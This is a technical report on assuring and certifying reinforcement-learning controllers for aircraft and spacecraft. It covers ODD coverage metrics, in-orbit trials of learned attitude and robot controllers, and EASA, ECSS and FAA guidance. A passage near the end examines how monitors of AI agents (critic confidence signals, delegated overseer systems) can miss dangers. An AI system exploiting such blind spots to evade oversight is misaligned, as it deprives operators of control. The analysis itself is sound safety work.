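The safety net checks every grid point because running a small network once takes little compute. Testing how encounters unfold over time takes more, and under EASA's guidance, developers should show that their tests cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure that coverage.

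The method divides each input into bins and counts a combination of bins as covered if at least one test falls into it. For VerticalCAS, the vertical system described above, this gives 55 million combinations. Assuming that the intruder flies level and ignoring the previous advisory reduces the number to 192,000. The method then removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically or are too far apart to meet in time. For example, an aircraft that can climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute covers 533 feet in ten seconds. With the 100-foot collision threshold added, any intruder more than 633 feet above or below can be left out when ten seconds remain.

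This leaves 76,416 combinations. The team's existing data contained 1.97 million rows from simulated encounters but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.6 per cent. A large number of tests can therefore miss most of the ODD, and the method lists the missing combinations for the developers to test next.

Some of the reductions are questionable as a basis for safety. Aircraft that are moving apart are in little danger if the policy behaves well, but a faulty policy could cause a collision by ordering one back towards the other, which is the kind of failure testers most want to find. Leaving out the previous advisory would make it easy to miss the kind of fault that produced ten reversals in 21 seconds. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that even full coverage shows only that each region was tested, not that the advice there was right.

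### What a deep RL agent lacks

Several features helped ACAS X win acceptance. Its policy is frozen and chooses from a short list of advisories that pilots already knew from TCAS. The developers could compare it with a trusted older system on identical encounters, and they required it to do at least as well on every measure. It acts only after other protections have failed, so if it fails to issue a needed advisory, the aircraft are no worse off than they would be without it. An RL agent that recommends actions in an established job could share most of these advantages, but one that replaces a controller or flies a new kind of mission would have fewer.

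A deep RL agent's main disadvantage compared with ACAS X is that it has no table. ACAS X's developers could use theirs to calculate the risk from every state and plot the advice, and if they changed a cost, they had a new table to check within minutes. The developers who compressed the table had a correct answer for every grid point, which a safety net requires. Developers usually turn to RL because their problem is too large for such a table. The Bluebird air traffic agent receives eight numbers for just two aircraft. If each number were divided into 20 steps, a table would need 25.6 billion states, and every further aircraft would multiply that by 160,000.

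Baheri, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems*, list three barriers to certifying learned components: incomplete requirements, too few workable verification methods, and opaque designs. Using a table greatly reduced the last two for ACAS X. The requirements were still incomplete, since the developers discovered that they needed a rule against repeated reversals only after the optimiser had produced them. Approval was still not easy. Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) point out that validating ACAS X, the replacement for TCAS, required expensive and time-consuming new tools, and that regulators are often wary of directly optimised systems, sometimes rightly.

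Developers of an RL agent could borrow part of the method by computing a table for a simplified version of the task, such as two aircraft at a time, and investigating every state in which the agent's action differs from the table's. This could expose serious mistakes, but it would provide little evidence about how the agent handles situations that arise only when many aircraft interact. Those situations are often the reason for using RL.

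## Controllers trained in simulation and flown in space

A spacecraft controller trained by reinforcement learning has no table like ACAS X's, so its developers rely on simulated tests and must then check whether it behaves the same way on real hardware. Teams have tried at least three such controllers in orbit. One flew a robot inside the International Space Station, one turned a small satellite, and one chose where another small satellite should point. All three broadly worked, but the flights were short, and a failure would probably have done little harm.

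### What opens the gap

Every simulator leaves something out. When a spacecraft turns, fuel sloshes in its tank and any large solar panels flex. Engineers usually treat both as disturbances, as Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) explain in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*. Real sensors add errors, and motors can respond late, fail to respond to small commands or wear out. The controller's commands also pass through other software, which may handle them more slowly than the simulator did.

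Feedback compensates for some of these differences. A controller measures the result of each action and adjusts the next one, so a motor that is 5 per cent weaker than its model usually does little harm. Delays cause more trouble. If a satellite is turning at 5 degrees per second and its motors respond two seconds late, it will turn at least another 10 degrees before it starts to slow down. A policy trained without this delay is unlikely to have learned to brake early.

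Neural networks tend to do well within the range of their training examples and badly outside it. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for varying the conditions during training.

### Domain randomisation and staged training

Domain randomisation means changing the simulator's parameters between training episodes so that the policy cannot depend on any single set of values. Djebko and colleagues used it to train a controller for InnoCube, a German satellite. They varied the orbit and the satellite's moments of inertia, which determine how hard it is to turn. The inertia varied by up to 15 per cent on each axis, although their final estimate of the inertia was within 2.5 per cent of the one from the design drawings.

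They based the sensor errors on measurements. The team put an engineering model of the satellite in a cooled vacuum chamber and recorded its sensors while it warmed up. In training, the simulator then calculated each reading as:

reading = true value + bias + noise

It drew a new bias for each episode and new noise for each step, both from distributions 20 per cent wider than the measured ones. On one axis of the gyroscope, which measures rotation, a typical bias was 0.02 degrees per second. If the satellite works out its direction by adding up these readings, this bias produces an error of 1.2 degrees after a minute. The noise in a single reading was almost as large, but it mostly cancels out and would add only about 0.1 degrees over the same minute.

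Domain randomisation covers only what developers think to vary. They must also judge how wide to make the ranges, because narrow ranges may exclude the real spacecraft and wide ones can make the task too hard to learn from scratch. Developers can avoid the second problem by training the policy in stages, known as a curriculum, starting with an easy version of the task and then increasing the variation.

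### APIARY: a robot inside the space station

On 27 May 2025, a team from the US Naval Research Laboratory used a reinforcement learning policy to fly Astrobee, a cube-shaped NASA robot about 30 centimetres across. Astrobee uses electric fans to move around inside the International Space Station. The policy received the robot's speed, its rotation rate, and its distance and angle from a goal. It returned the force and torque to apply, and the robot's existing software controlled the fans to produce them. The network had only two layers of 64 neurons because it had to fit into the spare capacity of the robot's computer.

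Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, describe the training. It used 10,000 simulated robots in parallel, and penalised high speeds. The reward for being e metres from the goal was proportional to:

1 − tanh(e/0.1)

This expression equals 1 at the goal, 0.24 at 10 centimetres away and about 0.0001 at half a metre away. A robot that starts far from its goal therefore gets almost no guidance. This may be why a policy trained on random goals from the start learned so little.

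The 22-level curriculum began with a fixed goal half a metre away. Each simulated robot moved up a level after keeping its reward above a threshold for 1,000 steps, or 16 seconds. Later levels varied the goal's position and angle. They also varied the robot's mass, because the team did not know whether Astrobee would be carrying a payload. When testing in the same simulator, the team counted a manoeuvre as a success if the robot came within 10 centimetres and 20 degrees of its goal.

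| Training | Success at normal mass (9.1 kg) | Success with mass varied by up to 9.1 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Random goals from the start | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Curriculum, mass varied by up to 1.5 kg (the policy that flew) | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Curriculum, mass varied by up to 9.1 kg | 95.4% | 92.1% |

The curriculum helped a great deal, but the policy that flew still failed about one manoeuvre in twelve in the simulator it was trained in, even by a tolerant standard.

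The team next ran the policy in NASA's simulator, which uses the robot's real control software. The policy overshot slightly when leaving the dock and rotated off course more than the standard controller did. When the team removed mass from the simulated robot, the policy was about as robust as the standard controller, so training for different masses gave it no clear advantage.

The last ground tests took place at NASA's Granite Lab, where a twin of the robot floats on air bearings above a two-metre granite table. Under the policy, the robot drifted sideways and twisted a little, but it finished within the permitted error, both with and without a robotic arm attached. On the table, the robot can only slide in two directions and turn about one axis, so the other three kinds of motion had their first physical test in orbit.

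In orbit, the robot completed eight manoeuvres in about seven minutes. It left the dock, turned 20 degrees each way, moved half a metre and lined up to dock. The first docking attempt failed. The robot's software detected that the position error was too large and switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. The team could not establish the cause but suspects that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. A human operator started a second attempt, which succeeded while the robot was out of contact with the ground.

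A press release, Winget's *Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (2025), says that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt", which is hard to reconcile with the failed docking. One failure in eight is consistent with the simulated failure rate of 8 per cent, but also with a true rate as high as 47 per cent. The failure did provide useful evidence that the switch to a trusted controller worked in orbit.

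Chapin and colleagues state that the policy did not perform as well as the standard controller. The comparison is indirect, because they compared the real flight with an idealised simulation of the standard controller. They describe the flight as a demonstration of feasibility and say that future research must provide verifiable safety guarantees.

### LeLaR: turning a satellite

InnoCube is a CubeSat, a small satellite built from units 10 centimetres on a side. It has three units, weighs 4.2 kilograms and launched in January 2025. It turns by speeding up or slowing down one of its three reaction wheels, which makes the body rotate the other way. It also has magnetorquers, electromagnets that push weakly against the Earth's magnetic field.

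The University of Würzburg's LeLaR project trained a policy to control the wheels once per second. Its 39 inputs include the satellite's state now and one second earlier, together with the last wheel command, so the network has some information about how the satellite responded. While the satellite is within about 1 degree of its target, the policy's main reward per step in the original training was:

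1 + 1/(p + 0.1)

Here p measures how fast the satellite is rotating. The reward reaches 11 when the satellite is still, but approaching the target from further away earns at most 1. The reward therefore strongly favored a policy that reached the 1-degree band and stopped there.

The first manoeuvre took place on 30 October 2025. Shortly beforehand, the operators had tightened the safety limits, which cut the wheels' torque to about 15 per cent of the maximum available in training. The policy still brought the satellite to within 1 degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds and kept it there for the remaining 276 seconds, with a largest error of 0.66 degrees. This was good evidence that the policy could tolerate much weaker actuators than it had trained with.

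The team then trained the policy further with the new limits, larger magnetic disturbances and a penalty for turning too fast. On 17 December the new version made seven manoeuvres in a row, the last six identical. The team also simulated these manoeuvres, using the starting conditions from the flight. The satellite's conventional controller had attempted the same sequence on 15 December. That controller applies a torque that grows with the pointing error and opposes the rotation.

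| Manoeuvre | Learned policy in orbit | Learned policy in simulation | Conventional controller in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 s | 14 s | Did not settle |
| 2 | 92 s | 38 s | Did not settle |
| 3 | 66 s | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 44 s | 36 s | Did not settle |
| 5 | 96 s | 38 s | 72 s |
| 6 | 74 s | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 44 s | 36 s | Did not settle |

Settling means staying within 1 degree on every axis for at least 15 seconds. In a second, more varied set of six manoeuvres, the learned policy settled every time, in 52 to 124 seconds, while the conventional controller settled in two of the six.

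This does not show that RL is better than conventional control, because the policy was trained explicitly for 1-degree precision and the conventional controller had never been tuned for it. The conventional controller's developers only needed it to point the antennas away from the Earth to within 90 degrees, and a reflector at a ground station to within 17 degrees. With the limit relaxed to 2 degrees, the conventional controller settled in every manoeuvre, and its movements were smoother. A fairer test would use a conventional controller tuned for the same goal.

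The six identical manoeuvres each took almost exactly the same time in the simulator, but in orbit they took nearly twice as long on average, and the slowest took more than twice as long as the fastest. The simulator therefore overestimated the satellite's predictability as well as its speed.

The wheels were largely responsible. Each wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, and the three did not start together. At low speeds, a wheel could stop responding and then suddenly jump, and its speed sensor could be wrong by more than 150 revolutions per minute. On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond for several seconds, and the satellite took 132 seconds to settle. The simulator did not model any of these faults. The satellite was also more magnetic than expected, and only one of its two sets of magnetorquers was available to compensate,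 but the extra magnetism was within the range the team had used in training.

Djebko and colleagues left the wheel faults out of the simulator to see whether the policy could handle them without preparation. It did, although a wheel that starts late is fairly easy to recover from when the satellite has nothing nearby to hit and can try again. The conventional controller was accurate to within 2 degrees with the same wheels, so the policy's success is weak evidence of any special ability to adapt.

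The measured pointing errors may differ from the true ones because InnoCube has no star tracker to measure its direction against the stars, so the team estimated the direction from the gyroscope alone. If the gyroscope had a remaining bias of 0.02 degrees per second, the satellite could drift by 1.2 degrees a minute while its data showed perfect pointing. The experiment therefore tested how well the policy follows its sensors. A mission that needed to photograph a particular place would also have to show that the sensors were accurate.

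### The limits around LeLaR

The team identified very fast rotation as the main danger because it could strain the flexible antennas, disrupt communication and reduce solar power. A set of rules called the Safety Cage limited the wheels' speed and torque. A separate monitor would switch off the active controller if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis.

The wheel speed limits were the main restriction on how fast the satellite could turn about two of its three axes. Based on the satellite's published properties, a wheel that accelerates from rest to its limit of 1,500 rpm can turn the body at about 12 degrees per second. The satellite turns more easily about its long axis, so the limit there was 700 rpm. Even at that speed, the wheel could turn the body at about 24 degrees per second, so the monitor was still necessary.

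Safety and power constraints limited each experiment to 15 minutes. If the monitor switched the controller off, the satellite would drift until an operator reset it. InnoCube can drift safely because the solar panels on all its long sides generate enough power while it tumbles.

The Safety Cage never had to intervene, which is encouraging about the policy, but the flights therefore did not test whether intervention would work. The 13 successes in the two main December experiments are also compatible with a true failure rate of about 21 per cent under the same conditions. The University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) claims the first tests showed that AI "can be reliably applied in safety-critical space missions". This is much too strong a conclusion to draw from short manoeuvres on a satellite that can safely tumble.

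### The Aerospace Corporation's CubeSat

Hobbs and colleagues describe a policy that The Aerospace Corporation and its partners used on a six-unit CubeSat. The satellite had to point a sensor in a required direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. The policy chose a series of directions for the satellite to turn to, and the satellite's ordinary control system controlled the wheels that turned it.

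Before the flight, the team tested the policy in closed loop, in increasingly realistic set-ups.

| Stage | Real components | Tests | Specific errors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | None | Thousands | None |
| Processor in the loop | The flight processor | 10 | Commands came too often; a mistake in calculating the commanded direction |
| Hardware in the loop | The processor, a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, and reaction wheels | 8 | None |

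The team also searched for failures with adaptive stress testing and used a more detailed simulation before connecting the processor. The paper reports that ground testing as a whole exposed design and integration problems, but it identifies only the two errors from the processor tests. The first left the satellite too little time to settle before the next command arrived. The second was in the code that turned the network's output into a direction.

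Both errors concerned the connection between the policy and the satellite. More runs of the simple simulation would probably not have found these errors, because they depended on how the processor and the surrounding software handled the commands. Ten realistic tests were therefore more useful for finding them than thousands of simple ones. Ten tests were still far too few to measure a failure rate, and the team had not yet tested how the policy would respond to deliberately introduced sensor or motor faults.

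In orbit, the Sun moved towards the direction the sensor was supposed to point. The policy turned the sensor away and kept it more than 45 degrees from the Sun. After about 1,250 seconds, the sensor was more than 30 degrees from the required direction, so the satellite no longer met its pointing requirement. Turning away was the right choice because avoiding the Sun was the safety requirement.

Hobbs and colleagues then compared the flight with all three kinds of ground test. The satellite's attitude usually differed by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences while it was settling after a big turn. They conclude that ground testing can accurately predict behaviour in orbit. However, they made these comparisons after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. Nobody knew those conditions precisely beforehand, so the close match was not an advance prediction.

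The match is still evidence that the simulator represented the satellite's motion well in this scenario, because using actual starting conditions doesn't guarantee a match. The LeLaR team also used them, and its simulated settling times were far too short. The policies' different roles may explain some of this, since the CubeSat's ordinary control system could handle the details of the wheels, while the LeLaR policy had to handle them itself.

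To test prediction properly, a team could simulate many plausible starting conditions before a flight, publish the range of expected pointing errors, and then check whether the flight stayed within that range. Hobbs and colleagues say that ground tests are mainly useful for showing trends and expected limits. The team would need several flights with different Sun positions to establish how often those limits hold.

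### What European guidance and NASA practice ask for

The main European guidance comes from ECSS, a body through which the European Space Agency (ESA), national space agencies and industry develop common standards. ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024) offers non-binding guidelines. It says that ESA and other space agencies had not yet finalised standards for qualifying AI, so each project had to define its own.

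The handbook grades software from A to D according to the worst effect of a failure and whether hardware, other software or an operating procedure can prevent that effect.

| Worst effect of a failure | Without a suitable backup | With a suitable backup |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic, such as loss of life | A | B |
| Critical, such as loss of the mission | B | C |
| Major degradation of the mission | C | D |
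| Minor or negligible | D | Not listed |

The handbook covers machine learning in categories B, C and D, but not A. A learned controller could therefore still be part of a function whose failure could kill someone, provided that a suitable backup exists. If that backup is software, it must meet the requirements of category A, so the most demanding assurance work applies to the backup rather than the neural network.

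Developers should start by listing how the learned component could fail. It might do nothing, act wrongly or act at the wrong time, or its input data might be missing or incorrect. They should then trace how each failure would affect the rest of the spacecraft, and consider extra protection against any failure that could cause the loss of the mission or worse. The handbook recommends surrounding the network with a "safety cage" of conventional rules and programs, with the advice "Do not mitigate ML with more ML." The LeLaR team followed this approach when it analysed InnoCube's failures and built its Safety Cage.

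One example in the handbook is a lunar lander that uses machine learning to estimate its height. Firing its engines too early wastes fuel, and firing them too late may cause a crash. A conventional program could estimate the height at the same time, and the lander could give that estimate more weight as it nears the ground. The lander would then rely on a program that engineers understand better, but this may mean ignoring the more accurate estimate when accuracy matters most.

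Testing should include realistic sensor noise that accounts for ageing, and simulated radiation damage that flips individual bits in the network's memory. If developers compress the network to fit a small computer, they should repeat the earlier tests on the compressed version, then test it again on the flight hardware. During the mission, they should watch for changes in the data or in performance. The handbook generally advises sending data to the ground, where engineers can retrain and check the model, rather than letting the model retrain itself on board.

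For category B, the handbook also suggests that the network and its safety cage share as little hardware as possible, so that one fault does not disable both. InnoCube's Safety Cage was a separate module, but it ran within the same attitude control software as the policy. This design was reasonable for a satellite that can tumble safely, but it would be harder to justify if losing control could end the mission.

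The handbook mainly covers supervised and unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from a dataset, so it is only a partial guide to RL. A chart from ECSS (2025) lists a new standard on machine learning software, which was apparently still in preparation in October 2025. A research project for ESA has developed further recommendations and applied them to detecting faults in satellite data, navigating by camera and observing the Earth. None of these test cases involves an agent that learns to control a spacecraft by trial and error.

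Chapin and colleagues report that NASA checks any modified software or experiment for its Astrobee robot at the Granite Lab before allowing it to fly. NASA also has a credibility standard for simulations in general, NASA-STD-7009. Neither is a general procedure for approving an RL controller on a major spacecraft.

### From a CubeSat to a crewed mission

The LeLaR project had about €430,000 in funding, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost more than $10 billion. A university can accept some chance of losing control of a small satellite in return for experience, but the operators of a flagship mission would risk years of work and an instrument that nobody could quickly replace. They can also use conventional controllers, which engineers can analyse mathematically and have used on spacecraft for decades.

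That caution could limit how much time RL saves. Chapin and colleagues report that, for a planned US satellite-servicing robot, a skilled operator needs hours or days to prepare and check a single operation of its arms. An RL policy that learned new tasks quickly could save much of this time, but the saving would largely disappear if engineers had to spend just as long checking each new policy.

How much evidence a controller needs depends on more than whether a crew is present. Astrobee flew inside a crewed station, but it is a small robot propelled by fans, and its standard controller could take over. The same policy would need a very different safety case if it steered a cargo spacecraft towards the station. Holding still might not be safe during a fast approach, so the backup would have to move the spacecraft away.

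Djebko and colleagues think controllers that can cope with unexpected conditions would suit deep-space probes well, because engineers cannot easily refine a probe's controller after launch. But InnoCube's protection depends on the satellite drifting safely until an operator resets it. A deep-space probe that tumbled might lose power and radio contact, so it would need a backup controller that could restore its attitude without help from the ground.

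## What aviation regulators ask of the learning process

The learned controllers that flew in space were experiments, and their developers largely decided for themselves how much evidence was enough. A manufacturer that wants to put software into an airliner has to satisfy a regulator, who will ask how the software was developed as well as how it performs. The industry has an established way to answer these questions for conventional software, but no aviation authority has yet finished writing an equivalent for RL.

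### Tracing code to requirements

The established standard for software is DO-178C, which the US body RTCA published in 2011 and EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-12C. Regulators accept it as a means of compliance, a method for showing that software meets their requirements. Before applying it, engineers work out the worst effect that an error in the software could have, which determines the software's development assurance level (DAL).

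| Level | Worst effect of an error | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every statement and decision, with proof that each condition can change its decision by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No set share of the code |

Suppose an autopilot has to disconnect when the pilot overpowers it. The developers write that as a high-level requirement, then refine it into a low-level requirement that a programmer can code from: disconnect if the force on the control column stays above 100 newtons for 0.2 seconds and the force sensor is working, or if the pilot presses the disconnect button. Reviewers compare the code with the low-level requirement. Testers write their tests from the requirements rather than the code. They would try forces just below and just above the limit, a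 failed sensor, and the button.

The developers record the links between requirements and code in both directions, so they can find missing functions as well as code that no requirement calls for, which they must remove or justify. They also look for code that no test exercised. At level A, the autopilot rule needs at least four tests, because it has three conditions (force, sensor and button) and the testers must show that each can change the outcome while the others stay the same.

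All this supports the claim that the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else, but it does not produce a failure rate. Although Level A software has met the longest list of objectives, nobody has measured its failure rate as one per billion hours.

### Where the tracing stops

A neural network passes much of this examination too easily. In a network the size of the one that flew the Astrobee robot, with two layers of 64 neurons, the program multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple function and repeats. An engineer can trace every line to the requirement "evaluate the network", and a single test may execute every statement. But the same code would run just as well with random weights, so neither check shows whether the network has learned its task.

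The behaviour comes from the weights, and there are 4,096 between the two layers alone. DO-178C lets software read settings from a data file if developers verify that each value is correct, but nobody can say what the correct value of a single weight is.

Stricter coverage rules don't help much either. In a common type of network, each neuron is either active or inactive for a given input. In a network of 128 neurons, a handful of tests might switch every neuron on and off at least once, but the output depends on which neurons are active together, and there are 2¹²⁸ combinations (about 3 × 10³⁸). Many can never occur, but the testers would not know which.

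*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing an industry standard for machine learning, describes the same gap, in which a machine produces the low-level design and engineers cannot trace it directly to what the aircraft needs. The FAA concludes in *Technical Discipline*, a page about its machine-learning research, that safety assurance for such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

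### The W-shaped process

EASA responded with learning assurance, proposing to shift attention from the code to the data, the learning and the verification of both (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). It said the main difficulty was showing that a model trained on a sample will perform adequately on new operational data.

EASA worked out the details with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing a camera-based landing system. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and the matching tests going up the other. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) describes how their first project added a second V for the learning, turning the diagram into a W.

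The aircraft's engineers first set requirements for the learned part, such as locating the corners of the runway to within a few pixels and reporting when it cannot. They also define the operational design domain (ODD), here the distances, approach angles, runway types, light and weather for which they will provide evidence. Reviewers check both against the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.

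The team then collects and labels images and divides them into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions during development, and a test set that it puts aside. It has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative. A label on the wrong corner is incorrect. If 2 per cent of real approaches face a low sun but none of the images show one, the data are incomplete. If half of the images show a low sun, the data may be complete but they are not representative, and the average test score will be misleading.

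Before training, the developers choose the design of the network, the measure of error that training will minimise, and the rule for stopping. They record these choices with the software versions and random seeds so that others can repeat the work. After training, they check whether small changes to the data or settings would have produced a very different model.

They then verify the trained model on the test set, against the requirements and with disturbances such as image noise. They also estimate how far its performance on new images could differ from its test score. One standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the largest likely difference after n independent tests, at a confidence of 1 − δ, as:

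√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 independent images and 95 per cent confidence, this is 1.4 percentage points. Consecutive frames of a video are not independent, so 10,000 frames from a few landings would support a much weaker claim.

The trained model has to run on the aircraft's computer, which may have less memory and use less precise arithmetic. For example, if engineers stored a horizontal position in a 2,048-pixel-wide image as an 8-bit number, they could represent only 256 positions, eight pixels apart. Engineers record every such conversion because each could change what the model does. They still develop the ordinary software around the model under DO-178C.

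On the other side of the W, the engineers repeat the performance and robustness tests with the converted model on the target hardware, and check its timing and memory use. An independent reviewer rechecks the data and the learning process for faults, such as images from one landing appearing in both the training and test sets. The team then verifies the requirements for the learned component, and finally those for the system around it.

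Generalisation to new data, completeness of datasets and robustness are probably the hardest of these properties to demonstrate. EASA reports that Machine Learning Application Approval, an EU Horizon Europe research project, worked on practical methods for all three.

### Reinforcement learning has no dataset to inspect

The runway network learns by supervised learning from examples that people collected and labelled. An RL agent produces its own examples by acting in a simulator, so several checks in the W-shaped process must be applied to something other than a labelled dataset.

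| | Supervised learning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Source of examples | A collection that exists before training | The simulator, the starting scenarios and the policy's own actions |
| Definition of a good answer | A label on each example | A reward for long-term results |
| One independent test | One example | One whole episode |
| Effect of an error | One wrong output | A wrong action, followed by a different situation |

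Recorded training episodes cover only the situations the policy encountered, so an assessor who inspects them as a dataset must also examine the simulator and the range of starting scenarios. An agent that learns early to avoid storms, for example, will collect little experience of flying in them and may cope badly when it can't avoid one. The episodes must also include failures, and crashes should not be removed as faulty data, because the agent learns from them what to avoid.

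The reward is harder to check than labels. A reviewer can count the mistakes in a sample of labels, but the effects of a reward formula appear only after a policy has been trained to maximize it. When Carvell and colleagues left the penalty for frequent instructions out of their air traffic reward, each remaining term worked as intended, but the trained policy still issued an instruction every sixteen seconds.

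Reviewers can at least work out what trade-offs a reward permits. Suppose it subtracts 10 points if two aircraft come too close and 0.1 for each instruction. Ignoring discounting, the policy scores higher by omitting an instruction whenever this adds less than 1 percentage point to the chance of a conflict. No controller would accept that trade-off. Because an ordinary reward only deducts points for outcomes that a safety requirement can forbid, developers need to keep the two separate and test the trained policy against the requirement.

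Assessing whole episodes instead of single decisions also shrinks the sample. In the Bluebird exercise, an episode lasts 300 steps, so 10,000 decisions amount to only 33 episodes. Hoeffding's bound on the error in the estimated share of episodes that end well is therefore 24 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 10,000 samples. Accuracy on single decisions is a poor guide to performance over whole episodes. If a policy made an independent mistake in 1 per cent of its decisions, only about 5 per cent of its episodes would be free of mistakes (0.99³⁰⁰).

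The hardware steps carry over with fewer changes, as long as the tests are closed-loop. Replaying recorded inputs on the flight processor would confirm the policy's outputs, but it might not expose a fault like the one in The Aerospace Corporation's satellite controller, which sent new commands before the satellite had settled.

### What Proposed Issue 03 adds

EASA develops its ideas in a series of Concept Papers. Issue 02 (2024) is a baseline for Levels 1 and 2. Proposed Issue 03, released on 3 June 2026 for comment by 12 August, adds RL, symbolic AI (systems that reason from stated knowledge) and Level 3, where a person may be far away or absent.

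mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, explains the ideas in the opening chapters of the 239-page draft. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims for uncertainty that developers have bounded and can manage. The ODD becomes a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who cannot trace an output to a rule can still show that it occurred within the conditions that the evidence covers.

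The draft also extends the W. Its first V now covers the management of scenarios and stated knowledge as well as data, all of which should be correct, complete and representative. This suits RL better than the older focus on datasets, because developers can specify and review the scenarios in which an agent trains. However, an agent could train on excellent scenarios and still have a simulator with the wrong physics or a bad reward, so the physics and the reward each need separate evidence.

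EASA proposes two forms of oversight for operation without a person continuously in control. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" monitors the operation. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI.

Remote oversight works only if the system can detect when it is in trouble. The Bluebird case study, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, suggests one possible signal, the critic network's estimate of future reward, which the trial could display as a measure of confidence. But the critic was trained on the same simulated traffic as the policy, so in a situation the simulator never produced, it might predict a high reward just as the policy makes a serious mistake. Predicted reward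 is also different from certainty, because the critic can correctly predict a low reward for a difficult sector that the agent is handling as well as anyone could.

Delegating oversight to another machine shifts the problem to that machine. If the overseer was trained in the agent's simulator, it may miss the same dangers as the agent. An overseer built from simple rules is easier to verify, but it will detect only the dangers its developers listed. It is also doubtful whether either kind counts as human oversight in any ordinary sense, even though people would have set its limits.

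EASA also suggests giving credit for a "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered the effects of a system's failures but not the accidents it prevents. Under the proposal, a system shown to make operations safer could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and a special EASA board would judge each case.

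A good argument for this is that refusing a helpful system also leads to deaths. But developers must demonstrate the benefit before the system has been in service for long, using evidence that the lower level would make less rigorous. EASA would allow them to gather data in "shadow operations", in which the system runs alongside the real operation. This is close to a real test for a system that only detects things, such as the runway network, but it is a weaker test for an agent that acts, because the traffic or aircraft never responds to the agent's decisions.

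The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, opposes giving AI operational authority, as Level 3 would. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the association, which wants humans to remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warns against rules that people could interpret as granting AI operational authority.

In September 2026, EASA still listed Issue 03 as a proposed issue, and its AI conference that month included a session on RL research. Concept Papers are not law, but EASA reports that it already applies the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for one project when existing rules do not cover a new feature. An RL developer in Europe could in principle seek approval the same way.

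### Rules and standards in preparation

EASA's formal rulemaking is further behind on RL than its Concept Papers. On 10 November 2025 it published a Notice of Proposed Amendment, NPA 2025-07, which is a draft of new rules for public comment. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA intends to extend it to RL later. (Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data.)

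Comments closed in March 2026. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which EASA had planned for 2026, will apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation, such as aircraft design or air traffic management.

Regulators also expect to rely on an industry standard. Since 2019, a joint committee of EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International has been writing ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's AI working group page, *WG-114*, now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft.

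The first issue will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service, up to level C or the equivalent for air traffic systems. Issue 2 will cover further techniques, including RL. Before that, the working group plans a report on what ED-324 lacks for RL, with a target date of 30 June 2027.

ARP4754, the aviation guideline for developing whole systems, lets engineers assign a lower level to one part of a critical function if an independent part can prevent the failure. A learned component limited to level C could therefore still contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, provided that the independent part met level A. The European space handbook describes a similar arrangement, in which the most demanding work goes into the conventional backup.

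In the United States, the FAA has published principles but no detailed method. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A frozen RL policy would count as learned, the easier category to assure. According to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the roadmap's seven principles include using existing civil aviation processes.

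Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a route to certification early. The FAA expected to be directly involved in such projects because they were novel. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US research report published in June 2026, covers work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which suggests that much was still missing.

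| Document | Status | Covers RL? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | No |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Yes |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft rules; comments closed in March 2026 | No; EASA plans to add it |
| Second EASA proposal | Planned | Its announced purpose is to apply the framework to each domain |
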